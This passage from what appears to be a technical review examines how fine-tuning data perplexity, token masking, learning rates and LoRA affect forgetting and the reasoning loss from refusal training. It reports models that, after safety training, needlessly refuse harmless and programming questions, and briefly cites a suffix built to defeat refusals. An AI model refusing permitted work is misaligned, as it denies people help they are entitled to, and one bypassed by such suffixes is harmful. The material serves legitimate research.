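| MATH, human | 2.45 | −14.1% | −17.8% |
| MATH, reworded | 2.11 | −1.1% | +4.8% |
| MATH, self-generated | 1.34 | +0.3% | +9.6% |

Within each training task, lower perplexity went with less forgetting, but the size of the perplexity gap predicted the size of the capability loss poorly. In MATH, the human and reworded answers differ by only 0.34 in mean perplexity but by 13 points in capability loss. The reworded and self-generated answers differ by more than twice as much in perplexity but by only 1.4 points in capability loss. A few extreme responses probably inflate the mean for the reworded answers, so a median might have fitted the losses better.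 Perplexity is also unreliable for comparisons across tasks. The reworded MATH answers had higher perplexity than the reworded MBPP answers but caused less forgetting.

The three versions also differ in more than perplexity. Llama solved only 213 of the 374 programming problems, so the self-generated set is smaller and leaves out the problems the model could not solve. The set's low perplexity also comes partly from sharpening, both through the temperature and through choosing the most probable answer.

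Correctness does not seem to explain the difference in forgetting. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama only on self-generated programs that failed their tests, it scored 77.0 percent on GSM8K and 80.2 percent on ARC-Challenge, up from 72.6 and 78.2 before training. But it did worse at programming, scoring 56.1 percent, compared with 60.6 percent after training on correct programs.

They also collected MBPP answers from five models, including GPT-4o, and plotted perplexity against forgetting for Llama. Answers with higher perplexity generally caused more forgetting, though the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Mistral 7B Instruct is an exception that the paper doesn't discuss. Its scores on the other tasks work out to an average gain of 4.9 percent after training on human MBPP answers and an average loss of 0.9 percent after training on self-generated ones.

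### Selective token masking

To separate the effect of surprising tokens from everything else that varies between datasets, Wu and colleagues went back to the human answers and changed only which tokens the model learns from. They call the method selective token masking. It works as follows:

1. Run the base model once over each prompt and its human answer, and record the probability of every answer token.
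2. Compute each token's own perplexity, which is 1 divided by its probability.
3. Mark the tokens whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. At the usual threshold of 2.5, these are the tokens with a probability below 0.4.
4. Train on the answers as usual, but leave the marked tokens out of the loss. They stay in the text that the model reads, so the tokens after them keep their context.

In the earlier example, "The answer is seventeen", the four tokens have perplexities of 2, 1.25, 1.11 and 10, so only "seventeen" exceeds the threshold. The model would learn from the first three words but not from the answer.

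In the main experiments, a threshold of 2.5 removed between 20 and 24 percent of the tokens, with these results:

| Model and training task | Other tasks, all tokens | Other tasks, masked | Trained task, all tokens | Trained task, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2% | +0.4% | −21.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7% | −2.9% | −22.8% | +7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7% | −0.2% | −2.2% | +3.2% |
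| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1% | −0.3% | −17.8% | +6.4% |

Masking removed nearly all the forgetting in all four cases. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the paper's tables give values from −0.3 to +1.9 percent for what appears to be the same run of Llama on MBPP with masking. Other models forgot less without masking. For OLMo 2 7B, masking reduced the forgetting after MBPP training from 9.1 to 0.5 percent. Gemma 2 9B did not forget on average in either condition, and its scores on the other tasks rose by 4.7 percent without masking and 2.6 percent with it.

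Results also depend on which model selects the tokens. When Gemma 2 9B selected them for the 2-billion-parameter version, the smaller model lost 3.8 percent on other tasks and 7.3 percent on MBPP, both worse than when it selected its own. This supports the earlier advice to score data with the model that will be trained.

### Why masking is stronger evidence, and where it is weak

Datasets with different perplexities usually also differ in wording, length, difficulty and number of problems. Any of these could cause the forgetting, so a correlation between datasets cannot establish that the surprising tokens cause it. Masking stops those tokens from contributing to training while keeping the problems, answers and context the same. If the forgetting then disappears, training on the surprising tokens was needed to cause it.

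It doesn't yet show that surprise is the reason. Masking any quarter of the tokens reduces how much the model has to learn from, so the comparison needs runs that mask the same share chosen differently. Wu and colleagues ran two such controls after MBPP training:

| Tokens masked | Llama 3 8B, other tasks | Gemma 2 2B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | −34.7% | −38.2% |
| Most surprising quarter | −0.2% | +0.4% |
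| Random quarter | −40.4% | −8.6% |
| Least surprising quarter | −33.0% | −7.9% |

With Llama, only masking the surprising tokens helped, as the theory predicts. But masking Gemma's most predictable tokens prevented four fifths of the forgetting, when it should have changed almost nothing, because it leaves every surprising token in place and removes very little from the loss. Ordinary training of Gemma on this data may have been so unstable that almost any change to the training setup would have given a better result. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so readers cannot check how much repeated runs would vary.

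Another of their experiments shows that masking many tokens does not by itself prevent a model from getting worse at other tasks. They first trained a model normally, then trained a fresh copy on only the tokens that had become easier to predict. When they trained on MATH, this masked 67 percent of the tokens for Llama, whose GSM8K score still fell from 72.6 to 48.1 percent. For Gemma it masked 39 percent, and the ARC-Challenge score fell from 74.7 to 6.0 percent.

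How improbable a token must be to cause harm seems to vary between datasets. When Gemma trained on MBPP, masking only the tokens with a probability below 0.001, about 6 percent of the total, cut the performance loss on other tasks from 38.2 to 2.9 percent. This suggests that a few very improbable tokens did most of the harm. With MATH, the same threshold masked 2.5 percent of the tokens, and the average loss, calculated from Gemma's task scores, was about 34 percent, barely better than without masking. Raising the threshold to 0.04 masked 9 percent and reduced the loss to about 7 percent.

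The paper's results for Llama on MATH are inconsistent. At the 0.001 cut-off, one table shows a loss of 19.6 percent, which would be worse than with no masking, but the task scores in another table average to a loss of only 4.7 percent. A developer could not safely apply a cut-off from these results to another dataset.

Masking also removes much of what is new to the model. The masked tokens in the MATH answers include many numbers and mathematical symbols, which are often the substance of a solution. Llama's score on MATH still rose, but the model could already solve such problems before training. Its gain of 3.2 percent on MBPP is 7 more problems out of 378. Neither result shows that masking lets a model learn to do something it could not do at all before.

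This would matter in safety training. In the earlier example of a fixed refusal, a threshold of 2.5 would mask only the improbable first token, so the model would train on continuing a refusal but not on beginning one. It might keep its reasoning ability simply because the safety training had little effect.

### Smaller updates and gentler training

A surprising token produces a large gradient, so masking may work mainly by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Wu and colleagues measured the size of each update as the L2 norm of the change in the weights. When Llama was trained on MBPP, the norm was 17.75 with human answers, 7.31 with reworded ones, 6.53 with self-generated ones and 0.55 with human answers whose surprising tokens were masked. The update from the unmasked human answers also spread over more independent directions.

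The size of the weight update only partly explains the losses on other tasks. Gemma's updates were nearly the same size with human answers (5.69) as with reworded ones (5.78), but its losses on other tasks were 38.2 percent and 3.2 percent. Llama's update from self-generated answers was 12 times as large as the one from masked answers, and neither caused any real loss. The direction in which the weights move must therefore also matter.

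To test the point directly, Wu and colleagues trained Llama on the full human answers while restraining the update by other means:

| Training on MBPP human answers | Size of update | Other tasks | Trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout 0.05, no weight decay | 0.75 | −9.2% | −9.8% |
| Dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.2 | 0.71 | −3.5% | −8.0% |
| Dropout 0.3, weight decay 0.5 | 0.54 | −11.2% | +2.9% |
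| KL penalty | 0 | −0.2% | +2.2% |
| Selective token masking | 0.55 | +1.9% | +3.1% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the trained weights towards zero. With the strongest weight decay, the update was about as large as with masking, but the model lost 11.2 percent on other tasks. This result supports the paper's conclusion that the surprising tokens themselves cause the damage.

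The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its predictions away from the base model's, complicates that conclusion. Training with it kept all the surprising tokens in the loss and almost eliminated forgetting. However, the weight update was zero to the precision reported, so the model had hardly trained. It still gained 5 problems on MBPP, so the gain of 7 from masking is weak evidence of learning.

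Training settings also affect how much performance the models lose on other tasks, even with the same data. Ordinary training used a learning rate (the factor that scales each update) of 0.00002. Making it 200 times smaller reduced the loss on other tasks from 34.7 to 1.6 percent for Llama and from 38.2 to 4.7 percent for Gemma. It also turned Llama's small fall on MBPP into a 1.3 percent gain. Replacing LoRA with DoRA, a variant that adjusts the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, cut the loss on other tasks to 1.9 percent for Llama and 8.5 percent for Gemma, but both models then did worse on MBPP than before training.

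In each of these comparisons, the human answers had the same perplexity under the same base model, but the loss ranged from severe to negligible. Perplexity before training can therefore at best rank datasets under a fixed recipe. The main contrast is also less impressive because ordinary training on human answers lowered both models' scores on the task they were being trained for. A developer who saw that would change the recipe before worrying about forgetting. Masking worked at every learning rate tested, so its practical advantage is that it needs less tuning.

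### Which abilities the models lost

Forgetting varied widely across benchmarks, which the average does not show. After Llama trained on the human MBPP answers, its score fell by 14 percent on BIRD, 24 percent on ARC-Challenge, 26 percent on MATH and 75 percent on GSM8K. GSM8K accounts for more than half of the sum of these declines.

Some of this may be a failure to present answers in the required form. GSM8K scoring uses only the number that follows a fixed marker, so a model that reasons correctly but omits the marker scores zero. Mistral scored exactly 0 on GSM8K after training on the human MATH answers, yet it still solved 16.7 percent of the competition problems, so it is unlikely to have lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic. Failing to follow a format still matters to users, but it is a different problem from losing the ability to reason, and probably easier to fix.

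On a separate test of following verifiable instructions, such as constraints on the form of an answer, Llama's score fell from 73.7 to 68.8 percent after ordinary MBPP training but was nearly unchanged at 73.8 percent with masking. Gemma's score rose from 57.6 to 61.9 percent with masking and to 60.2 percent without it, even though training without masking badly damaged its GSM8K score.

Training on MBPP hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Wu and colleagues gave the trained models a standard set of harmful instructions and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemma refused 98.5 percent before training, 98.8 percent after ordinary training and 98.7 percent after training with masking. They also report very little effect on Llama. Because ordinary training had so little effect on refusals, the experiment can't show whether masking protects safety behaviour. It also measures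 how coding data affects refusals, whereas the safety tax concerns how refusal data affects reasoning.

Yang and colleagues found that training on other data weakened refusals more. Llama 2 7B Chat responded safely to 99.8 percent of harmful requests before training, 82.1 percent after training on GSM8K with the original answers, and 87.1 percent after training with reworded answers. When the requests carried a suffix designed to defeat refusals, the rates were 88.9, 54.8 and 65.6 percent, respectively. Rewording the answers therefore prevented only part of the loss. The same models' scores on general knowledge tests barely changed after either kind of training, so whether a dataset appears to cause forgetting depends heavily on which abilities one tests.

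### A wider test of perplexity

The experiments so far cover a handful of models and datasets. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models under controlled conditions. They started from 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and used 10 English datasets covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. The main comparisons used 1,000 examples from each dataset. They evaluated the trained models on 12 benchmarks, ranging from mathematics to open-ended conversation.

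For many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger improvements. The paper calls perplexity a strong predictor, but shows this in a plot and gives no correlation coefficient. Semantic similarity between a dataset and a benchmark had a correlation of only 0.112 with improvement, which was not statistically significant. Average example length was also a weaker predictor than perplexity.

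Here, perplexity predicted the average change across benchmarks. That average combines the tasks a dataset was meant to improve with those it was not. A mathematics dataset could raise mathematics scores by a lot, lower several others by a little, and still count as a success. The average therefore doesn't show whether the model retained its other abilities.

The choice of base models widens the difference. None of the 12 had any training after pre-training, so they had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, and fine-tuning mostly taught them to answer questions in a usable form. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and could lose that ability. Low-perplexity data may be better at bringing out what a pre-trained model knows than at preserving what an instruction-tuned model can do.

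Other differences between the datasets could also explain the correlation. Training on FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks. Its knowledge questions average 22 words per example, compared with 397 in UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations that generally raised scores. Very short answers have few predictable tokens to lower their perplexity, and they also teach a model to reply without showing any reasoning. FLAN could therefore have both high perplexity and poor results without the perplexity causing the poor results. The weak relationship with length is some evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't show whether the format of the answers matters.

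Harada and colleagues found that larger weight changes in the middle layers went with larger improvements. This seems to contradict the masking result, where the models that changed least kept the most of their existing abilities. The two results are compatible because a pre-trained model has to change to become a good assistant, while a finished assistant trained on a few hundred Python problems mostly stands to lose abilities it already has.

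Their runs could support a more direct test of retention, which would correlate each dataset's perplexity with the change on benchmarks the dataset was not meant to improve. Each base model would need a separate analysis because a dataset's effects depended strongly on the model. Two datasets with similar effects on one model could have conflicting effects on another.

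## Reasoning loss after safety training, and the effect of the training method

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on code barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "safety tax" for reasoning models, found that training on refusals can harm reasoning far more than code training affected refusals.

### The experiment that named the safety tax

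Huang and colleagues' main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it from Qwen 32B Instruct, an ordinary assistant, using examples with reasoning traces. In each run, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, with five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005. One run used DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, and another used examples from SafeChain, whose responses contain long reasoning traces.

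They tested reasoning on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500). To test safety, they sent each model 1,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
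| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training raised the reasoning average by 22.6 points but made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests. Safety training with DirectRefusal fixed this but lowered the average by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered it by 7.1 points but only halved the harmful answers.

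*SAVeR²* (2026) turns this comparison into a formula. If J is a model's reasoning score, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards, then

$$\text{safety tax}=\max\big(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big)$$

By this definition, DirectRefusal's tax on s1.1-32B is 30.9 points. That figure includes the whole fall after safety training, but part of the fall could come from training on any data at that learning rate. Separating the two effects would require a control run on harmless data with the same settings.

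Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two more reasoning models built on Qwen 32B Instruct. DirectRefusal lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.6 to 40.4 percent and LIMO-32B from 49.5 to 34.9 percent. Like s1.1-32B, both ended at or below the 40.4 percent that Qwen had scored before any reasoning training. This is roughly what we would expect if the models had stopped reasoning at length before answering.

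SafeChain's effect depended much more on the model. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5 percent before training and 30.5 percent after. The DeepSeek model lost 1.0 point, or two questions. Since another DeepSeek reasoning model had written the SafeChain responses, Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data from a model's own distribution does less harm, an idea Xie and colleagues later tested. The evidence for it here is thin. The DeepSeek model's harmful answers also fell by less than 9 points, so the training may have changed the model less. Nobody measured the data's perplexity under the three models.

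The two datasets also contain different requests. DirectRefusal's requests and the test requests both come from BeaverTails, which probably gives DirectRefusal an advantage on the safety score.

### Four datasets that later studies reuse

DirectRefusal has 1,000 examples. Each pairs a harmful request with the same six-word thought and a short refusal taken from an existing dataset.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the SafeChain dataset from 50,000 requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer each request five times. They kept a request only if a safety classifier passed all five responses, then chose one of those responses at random. This left 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 have harmless requests. Huang and colleagues sampled only from the plainly harmful ones, so their version lacks the examples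 of the model reasoning through ordinary requests.

The STAR-1 dataset has 1,000 examples and took more steps to build. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm and gave each request, with the relevant policy, to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. GPT-4o graded the responses on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of sources and harms.

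*R1-ACT* (2025) introduces a dataset of 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Each reasoning trace contains a restatement of the problem and a judgement of whether the request is harmful, then either ends or continues to a solution. GPT-4o generated the judgements for the harmful requests. The traces for harmful requests end in a fixed sentence and are followed by an empty answer.

For each form, the table shows invented responses to the request "How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing?" Their fixed phrases follow the real datasets.

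| Dataset | Reasoning trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | I should not answer this question! | I can't help you read someone's private diary. You could try talking to your sister instead. |
| SafeChain | Okay, so someone wants to read their sister's diary in secret. Maybe they're worried about her, or maybe just curious. Hmm, a diary is private either way... (several more paragraphs) | I can't help with that, because a diary is private. If you're worried about her, ask her how she's doing. |
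| STAR-1 | Okay, the user wants to get into a private diary. Under the privacy policy, rule 2, I have to decline requests for someone's personal writing. I should be kind about it and offer an alternative... | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. An honest conversation might get you further. |
| R1-ACT | The user wants to read a diary without permission. I think this instruction is harmful because it invades the sister's privacy. Therefore, no further consideration is necessary. | (empty) |

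Under a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, SafeChain should have the lowest perplexity of the four. Its traces begin the way such a model's outputs usually do and ramble in the same style, and their length reduces the effect of any surprising token on the per-token average.

STAR-1 shares the style, but its traces cite policies that were given to DeepSeek-R1 and not to the trained model. Suppose a 200-token trace averages 0.5 nats per token, except for 12 policy-reference tokens that average 4 nats. Those 12 tokens raise the trace's perplexity from 1.65 to 2.03. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.35 for STAR-1 under Qwen3-1.7B, so policy references are unlikely to be the only cause of the high perplexity.

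DirectRefusal and R1-ACT are harder to predict. Like the fixed refusal in the earlier example, their fixed sentences may be improbable only at the start. The token that matters most in DirectRefusal may be the marker that closes the thought after six words. A model that normally reasons for hundreds of words would give that marker a very low probability, and training on it a thousand times per epoch teaches the model to stop thinking early. Yet the marker is only one of several dozen tokens in the average. R1-ACT has a similar token where the response ends without an answer.

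### Does the form of the response matter?

Jiang and colleagues compared SafeChain with a set of safe answers to the same 40,000 requests by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that writes no reasoning trace. They fine-tuned two reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

After training on GPT-3.5's answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 39.3 to 14.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 83.4 to 79.4 percent on MATH500. After training on SafeChain, it scored 39.6 and 83.6 percent on the same tests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 86.6 to 70.0 percent on MATH500 with GPT-3.5's answers and to 83.2 percent with SafeChain. The requests were identical, so the responses must account for the difference. But GPT-3.5's answers, unlike SafeChain's, lack a reasoning trace and come from an unrelated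 model, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these mattered.

Training on SafeChain also improved safety less than training on GPT-3.5's answers. On StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 harmful requests, the Qwen model's share of safe responses rose from 36.4 percent to 53.4 percent with SafeChain and to 95.2 percent with GPT-3.5's answers.

One of their results looks odd because the Qwen model's score on HumanEval, the programming test from the previous section, rose from 39.0 to above 62 percent with either dataset. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspect that the test software caused the rise. It starts every response with a sentence that introduces a program, so a reasoning model skips its usual thinking and does badly. The same sentence helps a model that has learned to refuse too much, because it forces it to write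 code.

Some of the measured safety tax is needless refusal rather than lost reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that their fully fine-tuned models often refused programming questions unless the software forced them to begin, and a refused question counts as wrong. DirectRefusal contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would fit its data perfectly.

Xie and colleagues measured needless refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. The base model, s1.1-7B, answered all of them. After training, it answered 49.8 percent with DirectRefusal, 49.2 percent with STAR-1 and 81.2 percent with R1-ACT. Reasoning accuracy follows a different order. R1-ACT caused the least needless refusal but left reasoning accuracy at 21.1 percent, nearly as low as DirectRefusal did. Refusals therefore can't fully explain the loss of reasoning accuracy, unless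 models refuse mathematics questions at very different rates from XSTest questions.

Harmless examples seem to help. Wang and colleagues added up to 915 harmless requests to STAR-1, each with a reasoning trace and answer from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over two models, the share of XSTest questions answered rose from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, and the reasoning score rose from 56.3 to 57.2 percent. The average safety score fell from 94.0 to 90.3. Perplexity is calculated separately for each response, so it would not show that a dataset lacks harmless requests.

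### The same datasets with gentler training

Wang and colleagues report almost no loss of reasoning accuracy from safety training on STAR-1. They fine-tuned all the weights of five DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.2, 3.0, 1.1 and 1.4 points for the four smaller models and rose by 1.3 points for the largest. Xie and colleagues' s1.1-7B lost 17.1 points after training on the same dataset.

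Both groups trained for five epochs, but Wang and colleagues' learning rate was 0.00001, a fifth of the other group's. They also used 128 examples per update, so training on 1,000 examples took about 40 updates. At these settings, the choice of dataset had little effect on reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 percent on reasoning before training, 57.4 after STAR-1, 60.6 after 1,000 SafeChain examples and 59.7 after all 40,000. The corresponding safety scores after training were 93.3, 67.1 and 70.6 percent.

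The contrast is similar for R1-ACT, whose paper reports that models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters kept their reasoning ability, whereas Xie and colleagues' model lost 36.7 points. But the base models and benchmarks also differ, so these contrasts don't isolate the effect of the training settings. The datasets rely heavily on text generated by DeepSeek, and they may well have lower perplexity under models trained on DeepSeek's outputs than under s1.1-7B. Perplexity could therefore explain part of the difference in reasoning loss.

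The comparison is cleaner for s1.1-32B, because Xie and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal run with the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. The GPQA results were similar, falling from 58.6 to 35.4 percent in the original run and from 60.1 to 35.4 in the repeat. But the MATH500 score fell from 91.6 to 48.8 percent in the original and only from 92.6 to 74.4 in the repeat. The average loss over the three shared benchmarks was 30.9 points in the original and 16.5 in the repeat. Xie and colleagues capped each response at 5,000 tokens, and details such as the batch size may have differed, so we can't attribute the gap to chance alone. The gap still shows how uncertain a single figure for a dataset's safety tax is.

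### LoRA as a remedy

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same data and base models. They trained each of three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal twice, once updating all the weights for 5 epochs and once using LoRA for 10 epochs. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.00005. They tested the model from every epoch on StrongREJECT and on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, sampling eight answers per reasoning question.

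For a weight matrix W, the matrix that LoRA adds is a product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here α is a scaling constant and r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix. With r = 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank 1 and changed only the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

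When trained on the same examples with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the models became about as safe and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. The paper plots these results without tabulating them. It describes slight losses for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the reasoning tests.

The method was based on the idea that refusing takes only a small change to a model. Earlier studies had found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity control refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how many directions full fine-tuning changed, using the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Most of that change was presumably unnecessary for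 refusing, and some of it may have disrupted the model's reasoning.

Further tests on the 14-billion-parameter model support this. Higher ranks gave no better balance between safety and reasoning than rank 1. On AIME and GPQA, training only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked as well as training all 48, but it worked slightly less well on programming.

### When LoRA should work

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove results for a simplified case in which both the model and its tasks are linear maps. The base task and the new task use separate sets of input directions, and the model starts with the exact solution to the base task. The constant C is the average squared size of the correct outputs, so a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C. Full fine-tuning, run until it converges, solves the new task perfectly but ends with a loss of at least C on the old one. For LoRA, let r_ft be the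 rank that the new task needs and d the intrinsic dimension of the base task, measured by its stable rank. If r is at least r_ft, then, up to a negligible term,

$$\text{base-task loss}\;\le\; C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{d}$$

Suppose the new task needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 4. If d is 100, the base-task loss is at most 3 percent of C. If d is 3, the bound equals C and guarantees nothing. LoRA should therefore protect complex abilities better than simple ones if the new task is simple.

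Even in this simplified case, the result for full fine-tuning depends on running it to convergence. The new task's inputs contain slight noise in the directions that the base task uses. The correct outputs don't depend on this noise, so training slowly drives the weights in those directions to zero. The weights in each direction change at a speed proportional to the variance of the inputs there, so if the noise is a tenth the size of the signal, the model learns the new task 100 times faster than it forgets the old one. Stopping early would therefore preserve most of the base task.

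Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the prediction about simple abilities by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't write reasoning traces, to refuse harmful requests. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. This agrees with the theory if following instructions is simpler than reasoning, but nobody measured the intrinsic dimension of either ability, and the model was also much smaller than the others. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct forgot a great deal after ordinary training on programming answers, even though that training used LoRA.

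A 2026 result from Xie and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, which combines LoRA with compressed weights to save memory, using rank 16, 15 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001. Reasoning accuracy was 58.0 percent, against 57.8 before training, but the safety score stayed at 38.3 percent, identical to the base model's on all three tests. The model had apparently learned nothing about refusing. The settings were adequate, because the same method raised safety to 98.7 percent with refusals that the model had reworded. Such a large difference between the two versions would be strange, so the first run may have had a technical fault.

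Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depend on the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method. When each method was given a suitable rate, LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.88 points and full fine-tuning's fell by 0.56. The comparison had been inconclusive, but with these rates the two methods were found to be equivalent, at 84.45 and 84.07 percent. The experiment did not measure forgetting, but it shows why a single shared learning rate is a weak basis for comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not try full fine-tuning at a lower rate, and Wang and colleagues' small losses with STAR-1 suggest that doing so could also have removed much of the reasoning loss.

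### One perplexity, several losses

Wu and colleagues' runs showed that the same data can do very different amounts of damage at different learning rates, and the type of update has a similar effect. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on DirectRefusal, updating all the weights damaged reasoning, while training a rank-1 addition barely did. The dataset's perplexity under each base model was the same either way, so perplexity can't explain the difference. It also doesn't depend on the number of epochs. Xie and colleagues' experiments with smaller samples show that the number of examples matters too, but a random tenth of a dataset has about the same perplexity as the whole.

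This makes it risky to combine results from different papers. A plot of perplexity against reasoning loss across the studies above would include DirectRefusal under s1.1-32B twice, at the same perplexity but with losses of 30.9 and 16.5 points. If low-perplexity data happened to be paired with gentler training, the plot would show a correlation caused by the training settings.

A fair test would train the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the reasoning losses at the same level of safety. If safety isn't held equal, a run in which the model learns nothing, like the QLoRA run on DirectRefusal, looks like a complete success. One way to compare at equal safety is to save the model after every epoch, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did, keep only the versions that no other version beats on both safety and reasoning, and compare the datasets along the resulting curves.

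Xie and colleagues' comparison of DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT comes closest to this. It used one base model and the same settings, and the average safety scores were between 98.4 and 99.5 percent. But how closely the models match in safety depends on the test. On BeaverTails, the three models gave harmful answers to 1.2, 17.1 and 40.0 percent of the requests.

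## Safety data written by the model itself

If low-perplexity data does less damage, the model itself is the obvious source of its safety data. Lee and colleagues built ThinkSafe on this idea, then measured the perplexity of their data and of rival datasets under each base model. Their paper comes closest to a direct test of perplexity on safety data, although they used perplexity to describe finished datasets, not to choose between them.

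### How ThinkSafe makes its data

A reasoning model can't simply answer harmful requests and then train on its answers, because reasoning training has often made it too willing to comply. ThinkSafe assumes that such a model can still recognise harm if something prompts it to. The method has five steps:

1. Take the harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain.
2. Put a short instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Leave the harmless prompts as they are.
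3. Have a frozen copy of the base model write one response to each prompt, including a reasoning trace, at a temperature of 0.6.
4. Run every response through Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and discard those it marks as unsafe.
5. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the base model on the remaining pairs of prompts and responses.

The filter in step 4 usually removes few responses. Lee and colleagues applied the method to the DeepSeek reasoning models from the previous section and to Qwen3, a family of reasoning models from Alibaba. The filter discarded 0.35 percent of Qwen3-4B's responses to harmful prompts and 3.3 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's. For the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it discarded 12.9 percent of responses to harmful prompts and 11.0 percent of responses to harmless ones.

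The wording of the instruction affects safety more than reasoning. On Qwen3-0.6B, placing the instruction after the prompt worked about as well as placing it before. Asking the model to evaluate the risks, or to examine the user's intent, made the trained model less safe. Its average reasoning score stayed stable with all four wordings, as we would expect if reasoning depends mainly on the source of the responses. The method needs a model with some earlier safety training because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a model without any may have no refusals to elicit.

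### Why the model's own safe answers are the closest target

The theory behind ThinkSafe asks which distribution of safe responses is closest to the base model. Fix a prompt x. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes response y, and let α be the probability that its response passes the safety filter. Discarding the responses that fail and rescaling the rest gives the filtered distribution:

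$$p^{+}(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ passes the filter}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Now take any source r that writes only responses that pass. Since p(y) = α p⁺(y) for all of these, substituting into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the same for every safe source, so the choice of data cannot reduce it. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, the model's own filtered distribution, which is therefore the closest safe target. A teacher whose filtered responses follow any other distribution adds to the divergence, however many examples it supplies.

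The refusal instruction complicates this because it changes the model's responses before they are filtered. Lee and colleagues first assume that the instruction multiplies the odds of every safe response by the same factor ω. The filtered distribution then stays exactly the same, while the share of responses that pass rises from α to ωα/(1 + (ω − 1)α). If 1 percent of responses pass without the instruction and ω is 99, half pass with it, so far fewer samples would be needed.

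That assumption is convenient but unlikely to hold exactly. An instruction that describes the prompt as harmful will probably favour refusals that call it harmful. Suppose a model without the instruction complies 80 percent of the time, refuses briefly 15 percent of the time, and gives a refusal that explains the harm 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that the instruction doubles the probability of the brief refusal and makes the explanatory one ten times as likely. The table compares this source with a hypothetical teacher that uses the two refusals equally often.

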